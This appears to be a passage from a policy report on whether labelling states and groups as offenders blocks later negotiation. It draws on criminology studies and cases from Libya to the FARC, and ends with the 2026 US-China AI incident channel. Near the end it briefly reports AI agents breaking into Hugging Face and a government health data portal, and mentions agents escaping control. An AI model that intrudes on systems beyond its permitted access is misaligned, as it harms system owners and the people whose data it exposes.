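Stating the criteria does not persuade every state to meet them. Iran and North Korea have each spent more than a decade on the Task Force's harshest list. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so removal would have brought them less new business than it brought Russia.

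A comparable list for AI would name developers that fail to report serious incidents, set out what they must do, and remove them after an inspection. It would most affect developers that want foreign customers or investors.

### Offenders with and without a criminal record

Florida courts come closer than any international body to labelling some offenders and not others after the same finding of guilt. A judge who sentences someone to probation for a felony may withhold the formal conviction. The offender then keeps all civil rights and may lawfully say on job applications that they have no felony conviction. *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) followed 95,919 people put on probation in Florida between 2000 and 2002. Those with a formal conviction were significantly more likely to commit another felony within two years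 than those without one.

According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, judges withheld the conviction in about 60 percent of cases, and 19 percent of the whole sample reoffended. The label did more harm to women, white offenders and people with no conviction before age 30. Chiricos suggests that people with a greater stake in meeting society's expectations have more to lose from the label.

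The judges did not choose at random. They may have withheld the conviction from people who seemed likely to stay out of trouble, for reasons not recorded in the court data, and those people would have reoffended less anyway.

In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021) largely avoided this problem. First-time felony defendants in Harris County, Texas, could escape a conviction by completing a period of supervision. The chance of getting this offer changed abruptly twice, so they compared otherwise similar defendants whose cases fell just before and just after each change. Over ten years, the offer halved the rate of reoffending and raised employment by nearly 50 percent. In their summary, *Second chance*, they add that the total number of later convictions fell by 75 percent.

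The Texas offer changed more than the label. Defendants had a strong reason to behave during supervision, since failure meant a conviction, and some of those without the offer presumably received harsher punishments. But Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found that the difference lasted for 20 years, long after any supervision had ended. The rise in employment also suggests that a record does harm because employers turn people away, and people without steady work have less reason to obey the law.

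### Trials of restorative justice

Neither the Florida nor the Texas study tests Braithwaite's idea that shaming works better when the community still accepts the offender as a member. Restorative justice trials come closer to testing it. In a typical restorative justice conference, an offender who has admitted the offence meets the victim, with family and friends of both present. They discuss the harm and agree on what the offender will do to repair it.

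The best-known trials are the Reintegrative Shaming Experiments, which police in Canberra ran from 1995 to 2000. Researchers randomly assigned offenders to a conference or to court. Among young violent offenders, conferences led to about 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than court did. Drink-drivers offended slightly more after a conference, and young people caught stealing reoffended at about the same rate either way. A 2013 review by Strang and colleagues combined ten randomised trials from several countries, with nearly 1,900 offenders, and found that conferences modestly reduced reoffending over the following two years.

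These trials assigned offenders at random, so differences in the offenders' conduct are unlikely to explain the results. The trials cannot show that the manner of shaming made the difference, because a conference also involves an apology, a meeting with the victim and an agreement to make amends. They also included only offenders who had admitted responsibility and agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about a government that rejects the accusation.

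### From people to states and firms

A person with a felony record lives under one legal system, and almost every local employer can find the record and believes it. Other countries do not uniformly accept an American label on a state, so the harms that drive the Texas results may be far smaller for a large state with partners elsewhere.

Backlash is probably more likely from states than the studies of offenders suggest, because leaders can gain at home from defiance. But a state, unlike an individual, can replace its leaders, and the new ones can blame the old for the conduct that earned the label.

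Firms fall in between, depending on how much they need foreign customers, banks or chip suppliers. They can also change their names or move staff to a new company.

Criminologists also measure a different outcome, which is whether people break the law again. A labelled AI developer might keep every rule and still refuse to talk to the agency that accused it. Of the studies described here, only Thomas's examines whether the parties negotiated, but she did not study labels.

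### Where the findings agree and conflict

Who applied the label mattered in the UN reviews, in the civil wars that Lundgren and colleagues studied, and in Chaudoin and Lim's surveys of the public in four countries. The money-laundering list from which Russia was removed and the Texas diversion scheme both told labelled or accused actors how to clear their names, and they produced two of the best results for such actors. No study has compared otherwise similar lists with and without a way off, so the benefit of offering one is plausible but unproven.

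Studies conflict on whether public criticism improves conduct, and much depends on which conduct the researcher measures. Franklin found less repression of protests after public criticism, while Hafner-Burton found slightly more torture.

The studies also conflict on who reacts worst. In Florida, the label did the most harm to people with the most to lose, which suggests that a respected AI company would be the riskiest to label. Listing restrained terrorist groups that were young and unsupported, but it backfired with groups that were well established or state-backed. On that evidence, labelling an established, state-backed Chinese developer would be riskier for Washington than labelling a new firm with little backing.

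## Negotiations with governments and armed groups that had been labelled

Few statistical studies record whether a labelled actor later reached an agreement with its accuser, but histories of particular negotiations show that a label need not prevent one. Libya, North Korea, Iran and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, all signed major agreements while on a US terrorist list. It is harder to tell whether the labels delayed or narrowed those agreements, or made them less durable.

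### Libya's disarmament

The United States named Libya a state sponsor of terrorism in 1979. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* (winter 2005–06) compares three phases of US policy towards the country between 1981 and 2003. Libya stayed on the list throughout, so the listing alone cannot explain why the policy failed in the 1980s, partly worked in the 1990s and succeeded in 2003.

They judge each phase by three criteria. Proportionality means the demands are modest enough for the available pressure to achieve, and above all that they concern what the target does rather than who governs it. Reciprocity means both sides understand which concession earns which reward. Coercive credibility means the target believes it will be worse off if it refuses. The outcome also depends on whether powerful people inside the target country stand to gain or lose from a deal.

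The Reagan administration wanted to remove Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, from power. American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit his family compound, but the attack strengthened him against rivals in his own government. Libya continued to sponsor terrorism, and in December 1988 a bomb on Pan Am flight 103 killed 270 people on board and in the Scottish town of Lockerbie.

By early 1991, George H. W. Bush had suspended the covert effort to overthrow Gaddafi. Washington and London then demanded that Libya hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya reduced its support for terrorism but kept seeking weapons of mass destruction. It also approached Washington twice in early 1992, through a former official and the former senator Gary Hart. The State Department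 told Hart that it would discuss nothing until Libya surrendered the suspects. This refusal may have delayed a bargain by years, but the victims' families would probably have opposed talks whatever Washington called Libya.

By 1998, African and Arab governments were pushing to end the sanctions on Libya, and the United States and Britain offered to let a Scottish court try the Lockerbie bombing suspects in the Netherlands. Gaddafi suspected that the trial would become an attack on his rule, but he gave up the suspects after Nelson Mandela and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on assurances that it would not. The UN then suspended its sanctions. In May 1999, American, British and Libyan officials began secret talks. The Clinton administration suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of a leak during the election campaign, and the Bush administration resumed them in October 2001.

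In August 2003, Libya agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion, and the UN ended its sanctions. On 19 December, Libya promised to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. The United States lifted most of its own sanctions in 2004 but kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006. Libya received most of its material rewards while still labelled.

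Officials did worry about the words they used. President George W. Bush left Libya out of the "axis of evil" in his January 2002 speech. Jentleson and Whytock cite a confidential source who said that British officials had persuaded the White House to omit it, to protect the talks. According to another account, the phrase was originally meant for Iraq alone. In May 2002, John Bolton, an undersecretary of state, publicly called Libya a rogue state. The talks survived, though they might not have if the president had said the same thing. The British later persuaded the White House to keep Bolton off the negotiating team, but this may have been more because he favoured regime change than because of the language he used.

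Gaddafi's disarmament lasted longer than the good relations it had brought. In 2011, he used force against an uprising, and 19 countries joined a military intervention. Chivvis notes in *Toppling Qaddafi* that the intervention began with a UN mandate to protect civilians, and that its interpretation became a central controversy of the war. The intervening leaders also tried to make Gaddafi give up power. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Air Power to Coerce* (2021), coercive diplomacy failed mainly because they demanded regime change. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

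North Korea's foreign ministry was already saying in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a way of preparing to invade the country. That account leaves out the uprising, without which the intervention probably would not have happened. But Libya had been off the terrorism list for nearly five years, so losing the label had not given its leader lasting protection.

### Changing the word alone

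On 19 June 2000, the State Department announced that it would call Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea "states of concern" instead of "rogue states". A spokesman said that the terminology had changed over the previous few months and that this did not signal a dramatic shift in policy (Bowen 2000, *Rogue States*).

If the term "rogue state" had blocked engagement, contacts should have increased after Washington dropped it in 2000 and decreased after the next administration brought it back. The opposite happened with Libya. Secret talks began while the term was in official use, stopped in the year Washington dropped it, and produced an agreement after it had returned. Engagement with North Korea did increase in 2000. Washington eased some sanctions on the day it announced that it was dropping the term, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang in October. But Washington had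 promised to ease those sanctions nine months earlier, so the change in policy came before the change in wording.

O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, argued that the old term "rogue state" left policymakers with only punitive options because it implied that these countries were beyond rehabilitation. She thought it also encouraged policymakers to isolate very different states in the same way and made European governments suspect that Washington preferred punishment. She wanted officials to apply the word "rogue" to certain behaviours instead of regimes, and to state in advance what a country had to do for sanctions to end. She also conceded that abandoning the label was not in itself a fundamental change of policy.

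O'Sullivan calls engagement incompatible with the "rogue" framework but notes that Washington engaged with North Korea during the 1990s. The label may have made engagement harder to defend without ruling it out.

Tanter (2003), in *Classifying Evil*, recommended keeping the word "rogue" because he thought it helped to mobilise democratic publics behind tough measures and interfered with engagement only marginally, if at all. Libya's agreement to disarm ten months later gives his view some support. But he also praised a policy whose ultimate goal was to replace such regimes, and Jentleson and Whytock believe that this goal would have made Libya less likely to disarm.

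The renaming was a weak test because all four states remained on the terrorism list, most sanctions stayed in place, and the old term came back before the new one had much time to take effect. The US government changed little besides its wording, so the episode is not evidence of what would have happened if Washington had withdrawn the accusation altogether.

### North Korea: agreements before and after the "axis of evil"

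The United States listed North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism in January 1988, after North Korean agents bombed a South Korean airliner. In 1994, President Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, included North Korea among states he considered chronically unable to engage constructively with the rest of the world. The Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea that October.

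Former president Jimmy Carter had made talks possible again by visiting Pyongyang in June. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors under international inspection. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. Both sides also promised to move towards normal relations. The label stayed in place, and the freeze lasted about eight years, although the oil often arrived late and the new reactors fell far behind schedule.

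In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". In October, US officials accused it of secretly working to enrich uranium. Washington and its partners stopped oil shipments to North Korea, which then expelled nuclear inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The label cannot have caused the uranium programme, which had begun before the speech. But Jentleson and Whytock think the speech made regime change look like a real threat. In November 2002, Kim Jong Il sent Bush a message through two prominent Americans, offering to resume talks if the United States recognised North Korea's sovereignty and promised not to attack.

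The best evidence that words mattered comes from North Korea's return to talks in July 2005. It had stayed away for more than a year, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had called it an "outpost of tyranny". It returned after she began describing it as "a sovereign state", and Jentleson and Whytock call her statements a key to the talks resuming. South Korea had also offered the North a large supply of electricity that summer, so even here the change of language coincided with a material offer. In September, the parties agreed on principles for disarmament, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea.

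In a later agreement, in February 2007, the United States promised, among other things, to begin removing North Korea from its terrorism list in return for steps towards disarmament. It removed North Korea from the list in October 2008, after the country had partly disabled its reactor complex at Yongbyon. The talks collapsed that December in a dispute over verification, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb the following May. Delisting won some concessions but did not create enough trust for the two sides to agree on how inspectors would check them.

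Donald Trump relisted North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism in November 2017, after calling its leader, Kim Jong Un, "Little Rocket Man" at the United Nations. Less than four months later, South Korean envoys brought Trump an invitation from Kim, and he accepted. The greatest threat to the meeting came in April 2018, when Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea's disarmament. North Korean officials reacted angrily, and Trump cancelled the summit before reinstating it a week later.

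At Singapore in June, Kim repeated a general commitment to denuclearisation and Trump promised security guarantees. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, and Kim paused long-range missile tests until 2022. But their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. Kim offered to close Yongbyon in return for relief from the main UN sanctions, and Trump wanted him to give up more. The leaders had insulted each other shortly before they first met, but at Hanoi they were divided over these terms.

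### Iran: a narrow agreement and an honoured stigma

Iran has been on the US terrorism list since January 1984 and was the third member of the "axis of evil". American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012. In March 2013, the United States sent a more senior delegation under William Burns, who had also led the later rounds of talks with Libya. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a deal, as president that June, and an interim agreement followed in November.

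Under the full agreement of July 2015, which also included the European Union and five other powers, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States had stopped insisting that Iran end enrichment, and the agreement did not cover Iran's support for armed groups. The United States therefore kept Iran on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and many foreign banks still avoided Iran because other US sanctions remained. Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and again called Iran the leading state sponsor of terror.

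In a later dispute, the label itself became a subject of negotiation. In 2019, Trump designated the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, as a foreign terrorist organisation. When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the nuclear agreement, Iran asked it to reverse the designation. Most sanctions on the Guards would have remained in place anyway, so the dispute was largely about status. Biden refused. US officials said in August 2022 that Iran had dropped the demand, and the talks then failed over other matters. The dispute over the label delayed the talks by months but probably did not decide the result.

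Iran's request does not fit easily with Dinler's argument, in *Global Studies Quarterly*, that Iran has turned its stigma as a sponsor of terrorism into a "Separate System of Honour". In her account, Iran's leaders draw on memories of past struggles to present foreign condemnation as proof of dignity. They also stigmatise rivals at home, which helps the regime survive sanctions and isolation.

If this is right, an Iranian negotiator faces an audience cost much like an American president's, because opponents can call compromise dishonourable. Yet the Iranian government signed the 2015 agreement and later tried to have the Guards delisted. Leaders can evidently take pride in a label in public and still give something up to have it removed. Pride may make a deal harder to sell, but not impossible.

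By late 2026, the US and Iran were divided by much more than a label. US and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, Washington and Tehran reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the US would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Trump sees progress as US and Iran hold talks in Qatar* (2026) reports that they agreed soon afterwards, at talks in Qatar, on a channel for reporting and recording violations.

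The memorandum soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported at the start of December that Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. In November, Trump called Iran's leaders a very evil group. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked him to say clearly that he wanted a deal and to take steps to build trust, according to 72news.ru's *КСИР заявил об атаке на американские радары систем Patriot в Бахрейне* (2026).

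Iran was listed as a sponsor of terrorism both when the two sides reached their agreement in June and when it failed, so the listing alone cannot explain the failure. The strait, the blockade and the recent war are more obvious explanations.

### The FARC and the "linguistic ceasefire"

The most detailed theory of how negotiators overcome a label comes from research on Colombia's talks with the FARC, which the United States listed as a terrorist organisation in 1997 and the European Union in 2002. *The effect of proscription on pre-negotiation* (Haspeslagh, 2018) compares how the government and the FARC reached the failed Caguán talks of 1999–2002 and the successful Havana talks of 2012–16. It draws on more than 50 interviews and 20 years of public statements by both sides.

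Terrorist listings multiplied after the attacks of September 2001, which should have led to fewer negotiated settlements, yet peace negotiations continued. Haspeslagh starts from this puzzle in *Proscribing peace* (2023). She argues that listing makes talks harder and longer, and that before talks can begin, the two sides need a "linguistic ceasefire", which she divides into three steps.

1. **Recognise the conflict.** President Álvaro Uribe, who governed from 2002 to 2010, held that Colombia faced a terrorist threat and not an armed conflict. On that view there were criminals to defeat but no opposing side to bargain with. His successor, Juan Manuel Santos, accepted in 2011 that an armed conflict existed.
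2. **Drop the terrorist label.** The government stops using "terrorists" as its name for the other side. Political scientists who awarded the book a prize stressed that this works in both directions, since guerrillas vilify governments too.
3. **Separate the act from the actor.** The government can still condemn a bombing or a kidnapping, but it treats the organisation as one whose conduct can change. Humberto de la Calle, its chief negotiator, condemned guerrilla terrorism in this way while telling business leaders that the talks offered a real opportunity to end the war, as Colombia Reports' *Six soldiers killed in southern Colombia guerrilla attack* describes.

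The third step closely resembles Braithwaite's reintegrative shaming. It also lets talks begin before the violence ends, which mattered in Colombia. Santos continued military operations throughout the talks, according to the UK government's *Colombia case study*. The two sides had agreed early not to let battlefield incidents interfere with the talks, and NOREF's *Designing peace* notes that they left a definitive bilateral ceasefire to the end.

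Colombian government and FARC representatives first met in secret near the Venezuelan border in spring 2011. They moved to Havana in February 2012 and announced public talks that autumn. The International Peace Institute's *Made in Havana* (2017) gives a short agenda much of the credit for the talks' success, since earlier talks had included many questions that the public did not want settled with insurgents. In the 2016 peace agreement, the FARC gave up its weapons in return for a political party, ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms, rural reforms and a special justice system for wartime crimes.

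The EU and the United States were slow to lift their terrorist listings of the FARC. The FARC asked the EU to delist it during the talks, and Sonnemans (2017) notes that the EU later suspended the listing, as the Colombian government wished, to help the peace succeed. The United States waited until late 2021, more than four years after the FARC had disarmed. By then it was withholding support from programmes that included former fighters. An article in Small Wars Journal argued that delisting would release that money and help remove the stigma from people who had kept to the agreement. The agreement has lasted about ten years, although some commanders took up arms again.

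The linguistic ceasefire may be a sign that a government has decided to negotiate rather than something that makes negotiation possible. Santos recognised the conflict the same spring that his envoys were meeting the FARC, so the order of events does not show whether the change in language led to the talks. The FARC had also lost more than half its fighters in a decade, and the army had killed several FARC leaders. Haspeslagh accepts that talks require a stalemate that hurts both sides, but argues that both must also change their language. To test her claim, researchers would have to find similar stalemates in which governments kept the old language and see whether talks began anyway.

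The United States had listed the FARC before the Caguán talks began, which also complicates the comparison, and a US diplomat secretly met FARC representatives in Costa Rica in December 1998. The talks that succeeded took place under more listings than the Caguán talks, which failed. The rest of the bargain can therefore outweigh whatever harm a listing does. This does not refute Haspeslagh, who studies how parties come to negotiate.

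Her claim about mediators is better supported. In a review of the book, Jensehaugen says that the listing greatly reduced the number of third parties who could help. The guarantors at Havana were Cuba, which was on the US terrorism list until 2015, and Norway, which had stopped aligning itself with the EU's list in 2006 so that it could talk to listed groups. The FARC still had mediators, but listing limited the choice mostly to governments outside the labelling coalition.

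### Did pressure and stigma bring them to the table?

Some officials believe that pressure and isolation produced these agreements. Vice President Dick Cheney called Libya's disarmament a by-product of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and pointed out that Libya's announcement came days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who led the first secret talks, replied that Libya had offered in May 1999, long before the invasion of Iraq, to give up its weapons programmes.

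Indyk's evidence is weaker than it looks, because Libya kept buying nuclear equipment. It received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000, ordered 10,000 more, and later obtained a design for a nuclear weapon. It opened its sites to American and British experts only after the two countries had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force contributed to the result but was probably not the most important factor.

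They put more weight on Libya's need for American oil technology. Sanctions had left Libyan engineers searching junkyards for spare parts, and by the late 1990s Gaddafi was siding with officials who wanted foreign investment. Economic need also largely explains Iran's agreement, since sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports, and military losses largely explain the FARC's. None of these explanations requires the label to have had any effect.

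Stigma may still have added to the pressure on Libya. Gaddafi wanted to be a regional leader, and O'Sullivan observes that ostracism can damage a ruler with such ambitions. His son Seif said afterwards that the deal would bring Libya out of international isolation. The UN's condemnation of the Lockerbie bombing also gave the sanctions a legitimacy that Washington could not have given them alone. But the UN had condemned an act and made specific demands, and Libya could end the sanctions by meeting them. The case therefore supports publicly condemning conduct more than it supports calling a government a rogue.

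It also matters who rejects the stigma. By the late 1990s the Organization of African Unity and the Arab League no longer wanted Libya punished, and their opposition pushed Washington towards compromise. Because the label had lost much of its support, Washington had a reason to bargain while it still had something to offer.

### Testing the conditions for success

O'Sullivan, Haspeslagh, and Jentleson and Whytock recommend overlapping sets of conditions for dealing with labelled actors. Five of the bargains compare as follows.

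| Condition | Libya, 2003 | North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, 2018–19 | Iran, 2015 | FARC, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands short of regime change | Yes | Yes | Yes, but full disarmament | Yes | Yes, but full disarmament |
| Reciprocal steps | Yes | Yes, though often late | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Credible assurances | Enough to reach a deal | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Private channel | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
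| Stated way to lose the label | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Domestic cover for the labeller | Good | Weak | Good | Weak | Mixed |
| Result | Disarmament completed; relations failed in 2011 | Freeze lasted 8 years | No agreement at Hanoi | US left within 3 years | FARC disarmed; peace has mostly held |

The evidence is strongest for **limited demands**, because Libya's behaviour improved after Washington stopped trying to remove Gaddafi. Other things changed too, including Libya's economy and an Islamist revolt against him. The Hanoi summit shows that avoiding regime change is not enough. Washington asked North Korea for the same thing it had asked of Libya, but North Korea had already tested its weapons, whereas Libya only had parts for a bomb it had never built.

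**Reciprocal steps** help parties reach an agreement but do not preserve it. Under the agreements of 1994 and 2015, the parties exchanged concessions step by step, and both agreements collapsed. In late 2026, Qatari mediators were again trying to get Iran to announce a nuclear concession at the same moment as Washington released some frozen Iranian money, according to UA.News' *US approves Qatari mediators' draft memorandum*. Acting simultaneously would spare each government from appearing to yield first, but neither could be sure the other would keep its word afterwards.

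**Credible assurances** are the hardest condition to meet. Libya asked for them at every stage and got them, but they did not protect Gaddafi in 2011. Iran got an agreement, but the next American president could leave it on his own authority. A label adds to this problem when it implies that the target has no right to govern, because a promise not to overthrow the target then contradicts the label. North Korea's return to talks in 2005 suggests that withdrawing such language can help. But even if Washington stopped using such language about Iran, Iran would have reason to doubt American assurances after a war that killed its supreme leader.

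**Private channels** were used in every agreement in the table, at least for part of the negotiation. IFIT's *La fase exploratoria del proceso de paz* (2021), a study of the secret phase in Colombia, describes this phase as when each side tests the other's willingness and they settle on a common goal. Secrecy also lets a leader find out whether a deal is possible before incurring any audience cost. A channel achieves little if one side does not want to use it, as Libya found in 1992. Since failed secret talks often stay secret, the published cases probably make private channels look more effective than they are.

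These cases offer surprisingly little evidence that telling governments how to lose a label makes them more likely to cooperate. North Korea was given terms for removal in 2007, met enough of them to be delisted, and still abandoned the talks. Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal without being given any such terms. The money-laundering blacklist worked better, perhaps because governments could leave it by passing new banking laws rather than giving up their main means of defence. A route off the list is more likely to change a government's mind when it requires a smaller concession.

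**Domestic cover** seems to matter most for how long an agreement lasts. Weeks after the Agreed Framework, Republicans hostile to it won control of Congress. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke a nuclear deal, and a later president did so. Libya's settlement was better protected because compensation had met the main demands of the victims' families and presidents of both parties had pursued the talks. *Bilateral Cease-Fire* reports that most Colombians supported their country's talks but doubted they would succeed. Voters narrowly rejected the first version of the agreement in October 2016, and Colombia's Congress approved a revised one. The Iran survey experiment showed that demonising language can reduce domestic support, so a label may damage an agreement more after it is signed than during the negotiations.

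Five cases are too few to rank these conditions. Serious talks also took place in all five, and nobody has a full list of the talks that labels prevented.

### How far these bargains resemble agreements on AI

Most of these governments and the FARC were negotiating with a much stronger opponent over weapons they considered essential to their survival. China is far stronger than any of them, and an AI incident channel would not require it to disarm, so the channel should be easier to agree on than anything in the table, and the fear of regime change should matter less. But the United States has less to offer or withhold than it had with Libya, so China has less reason to tolerate an insult for the sake of a reward.

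The closest parallel is the channel that the United States and Iran agreed on in the summer of 2026 to report violations of their memorandum. They agreed to it even though they had just been at war and the United States formally listed Iran as a sponsor of terrorism. The channel did not prevent the memorandum from failing once they disagreed about the strait.

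## Labels between states in AI diplomacy

The United States and China announced a bilateral incident channel 17 days after three American agencies called Chinese AI developers' conduct malicious. This case bears most directly on whether such labels block cooperation on AI safety, but one case cannot show what the two governments would have agreed to without them.

### Seventeen days in September

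On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and CISA published their advisory on distillation, which said Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies said the firms had sent requests by several routes to gain access the American companies had not authorised, and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that the six firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Also on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that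 the Chinese "distill our models" and could never get ahead. Less than two weeks later, he led the American side in talks with China about AI.

Beijing replied on 9 September. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolise the AI industry. The Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations or smears" and said in the same statement that the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

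In the case studies' terms, this is rejection and counter-accusation with some evasion, since "groundless" denies the charge while "common practice" suggests it doesn't matter. Chen and Li add that the ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Beijing never argued that companies may ignore each other's terms of use, so the two governments disagreed more about what the firms had done and how serious it was than about the rule.

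The Commerce Ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States went on to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation. It did not threaten to retaliate for the accusation alone.

Much of the reply was also routine. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry again complained of double standards when three US departments later warned American companies about new Chinese regulations. That warning announced no sanctions and did not call anyone malicious. The angry tone in September is therefore weak evidence that the word "malicious" did any particular damage.

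The talks took place in New York on 19–20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry, which had dismissed the advisory two weeks earlier, announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It was the first within the trade negotiations, but American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that, by Bessent's account, the talks resulted in a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline and aim for a common view of major risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

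Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House that week. The White House published the terms late on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry described them almost identically. Both texts provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for incidents and another exchange by November. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

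### What followed in November

Bessent set out his plans for the next round in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a sentence from his prepared text about exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and Sputnik gives the same sentence. He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

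Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a measure aimed at Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad instead of buying the chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

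Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is known only from Bessent's account.

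It is unclear whether the officials' own round took place, who attended or what it produced. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and that their teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda and the participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

It is also unclear whether the channel works. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials can agree to such a channel quickly, but it is useful only if someone at each end has the authority to share embarrassing information with the other side.

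Much remained unsettled after the September summit. Soon afterwards, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do when a party fails to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice in AI governance (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the piece). By raising failures to report, a Chinese outlet close to the government was asking for rules on violators.

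The definition of an incident could also bring September's accusation into the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If a stolen model counts, the United States could use the channel to complain about distillation, China would deny it, and engineers would have to send urgent warnings through the same channel. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A channel initially limited to accidents would let one government warn the other without accusing it.

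### Three explanations of the agreement

One explanation is that the label made no difference, and the earlier record gives this some support. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 ended without a published agreement, and the leaders' statement later that year covered only nuclear weapons. Cooperation increased in 2026, when the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue and a warning line right after Washington made its most detailed public accusation yet against Chinese developers.

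But the need for cooperation had increased too. VOA mentions two incidents from 2026. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Beijing and Washington could now each picture an agent doing the same to the other's systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, asked how either government would then assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A growing fear of accidents could have produced an agreement even if the label had made both sides less willing to reach one, and the label would then appear to have had no effect.

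The trade relationship may also have helped keep the AI talks going. Both presidents wanted to preserve a truce that expires in January 2027, and the same two officials were negotiating tariffs. A label might do more damage to talks that covered only AI safety.

A second explanation is that the label narrowed the agreement to incident warnings. This is plausible, since an accusation of copying makes a government warier of sharing anything about its country's models. The best evidence would be a subject that was on the negotiators' agenda before 8 September and dropped afterwards. Nothing published shows one, and the narrow result has other explanations. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that a shortage of time had pushed specific questions back to November. They may have been trying to make the result look better, but they could as easily have blamed the American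 accusation and did not. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he would probably have resisted limits on AI development whatever his agencies had called DeepSeek.

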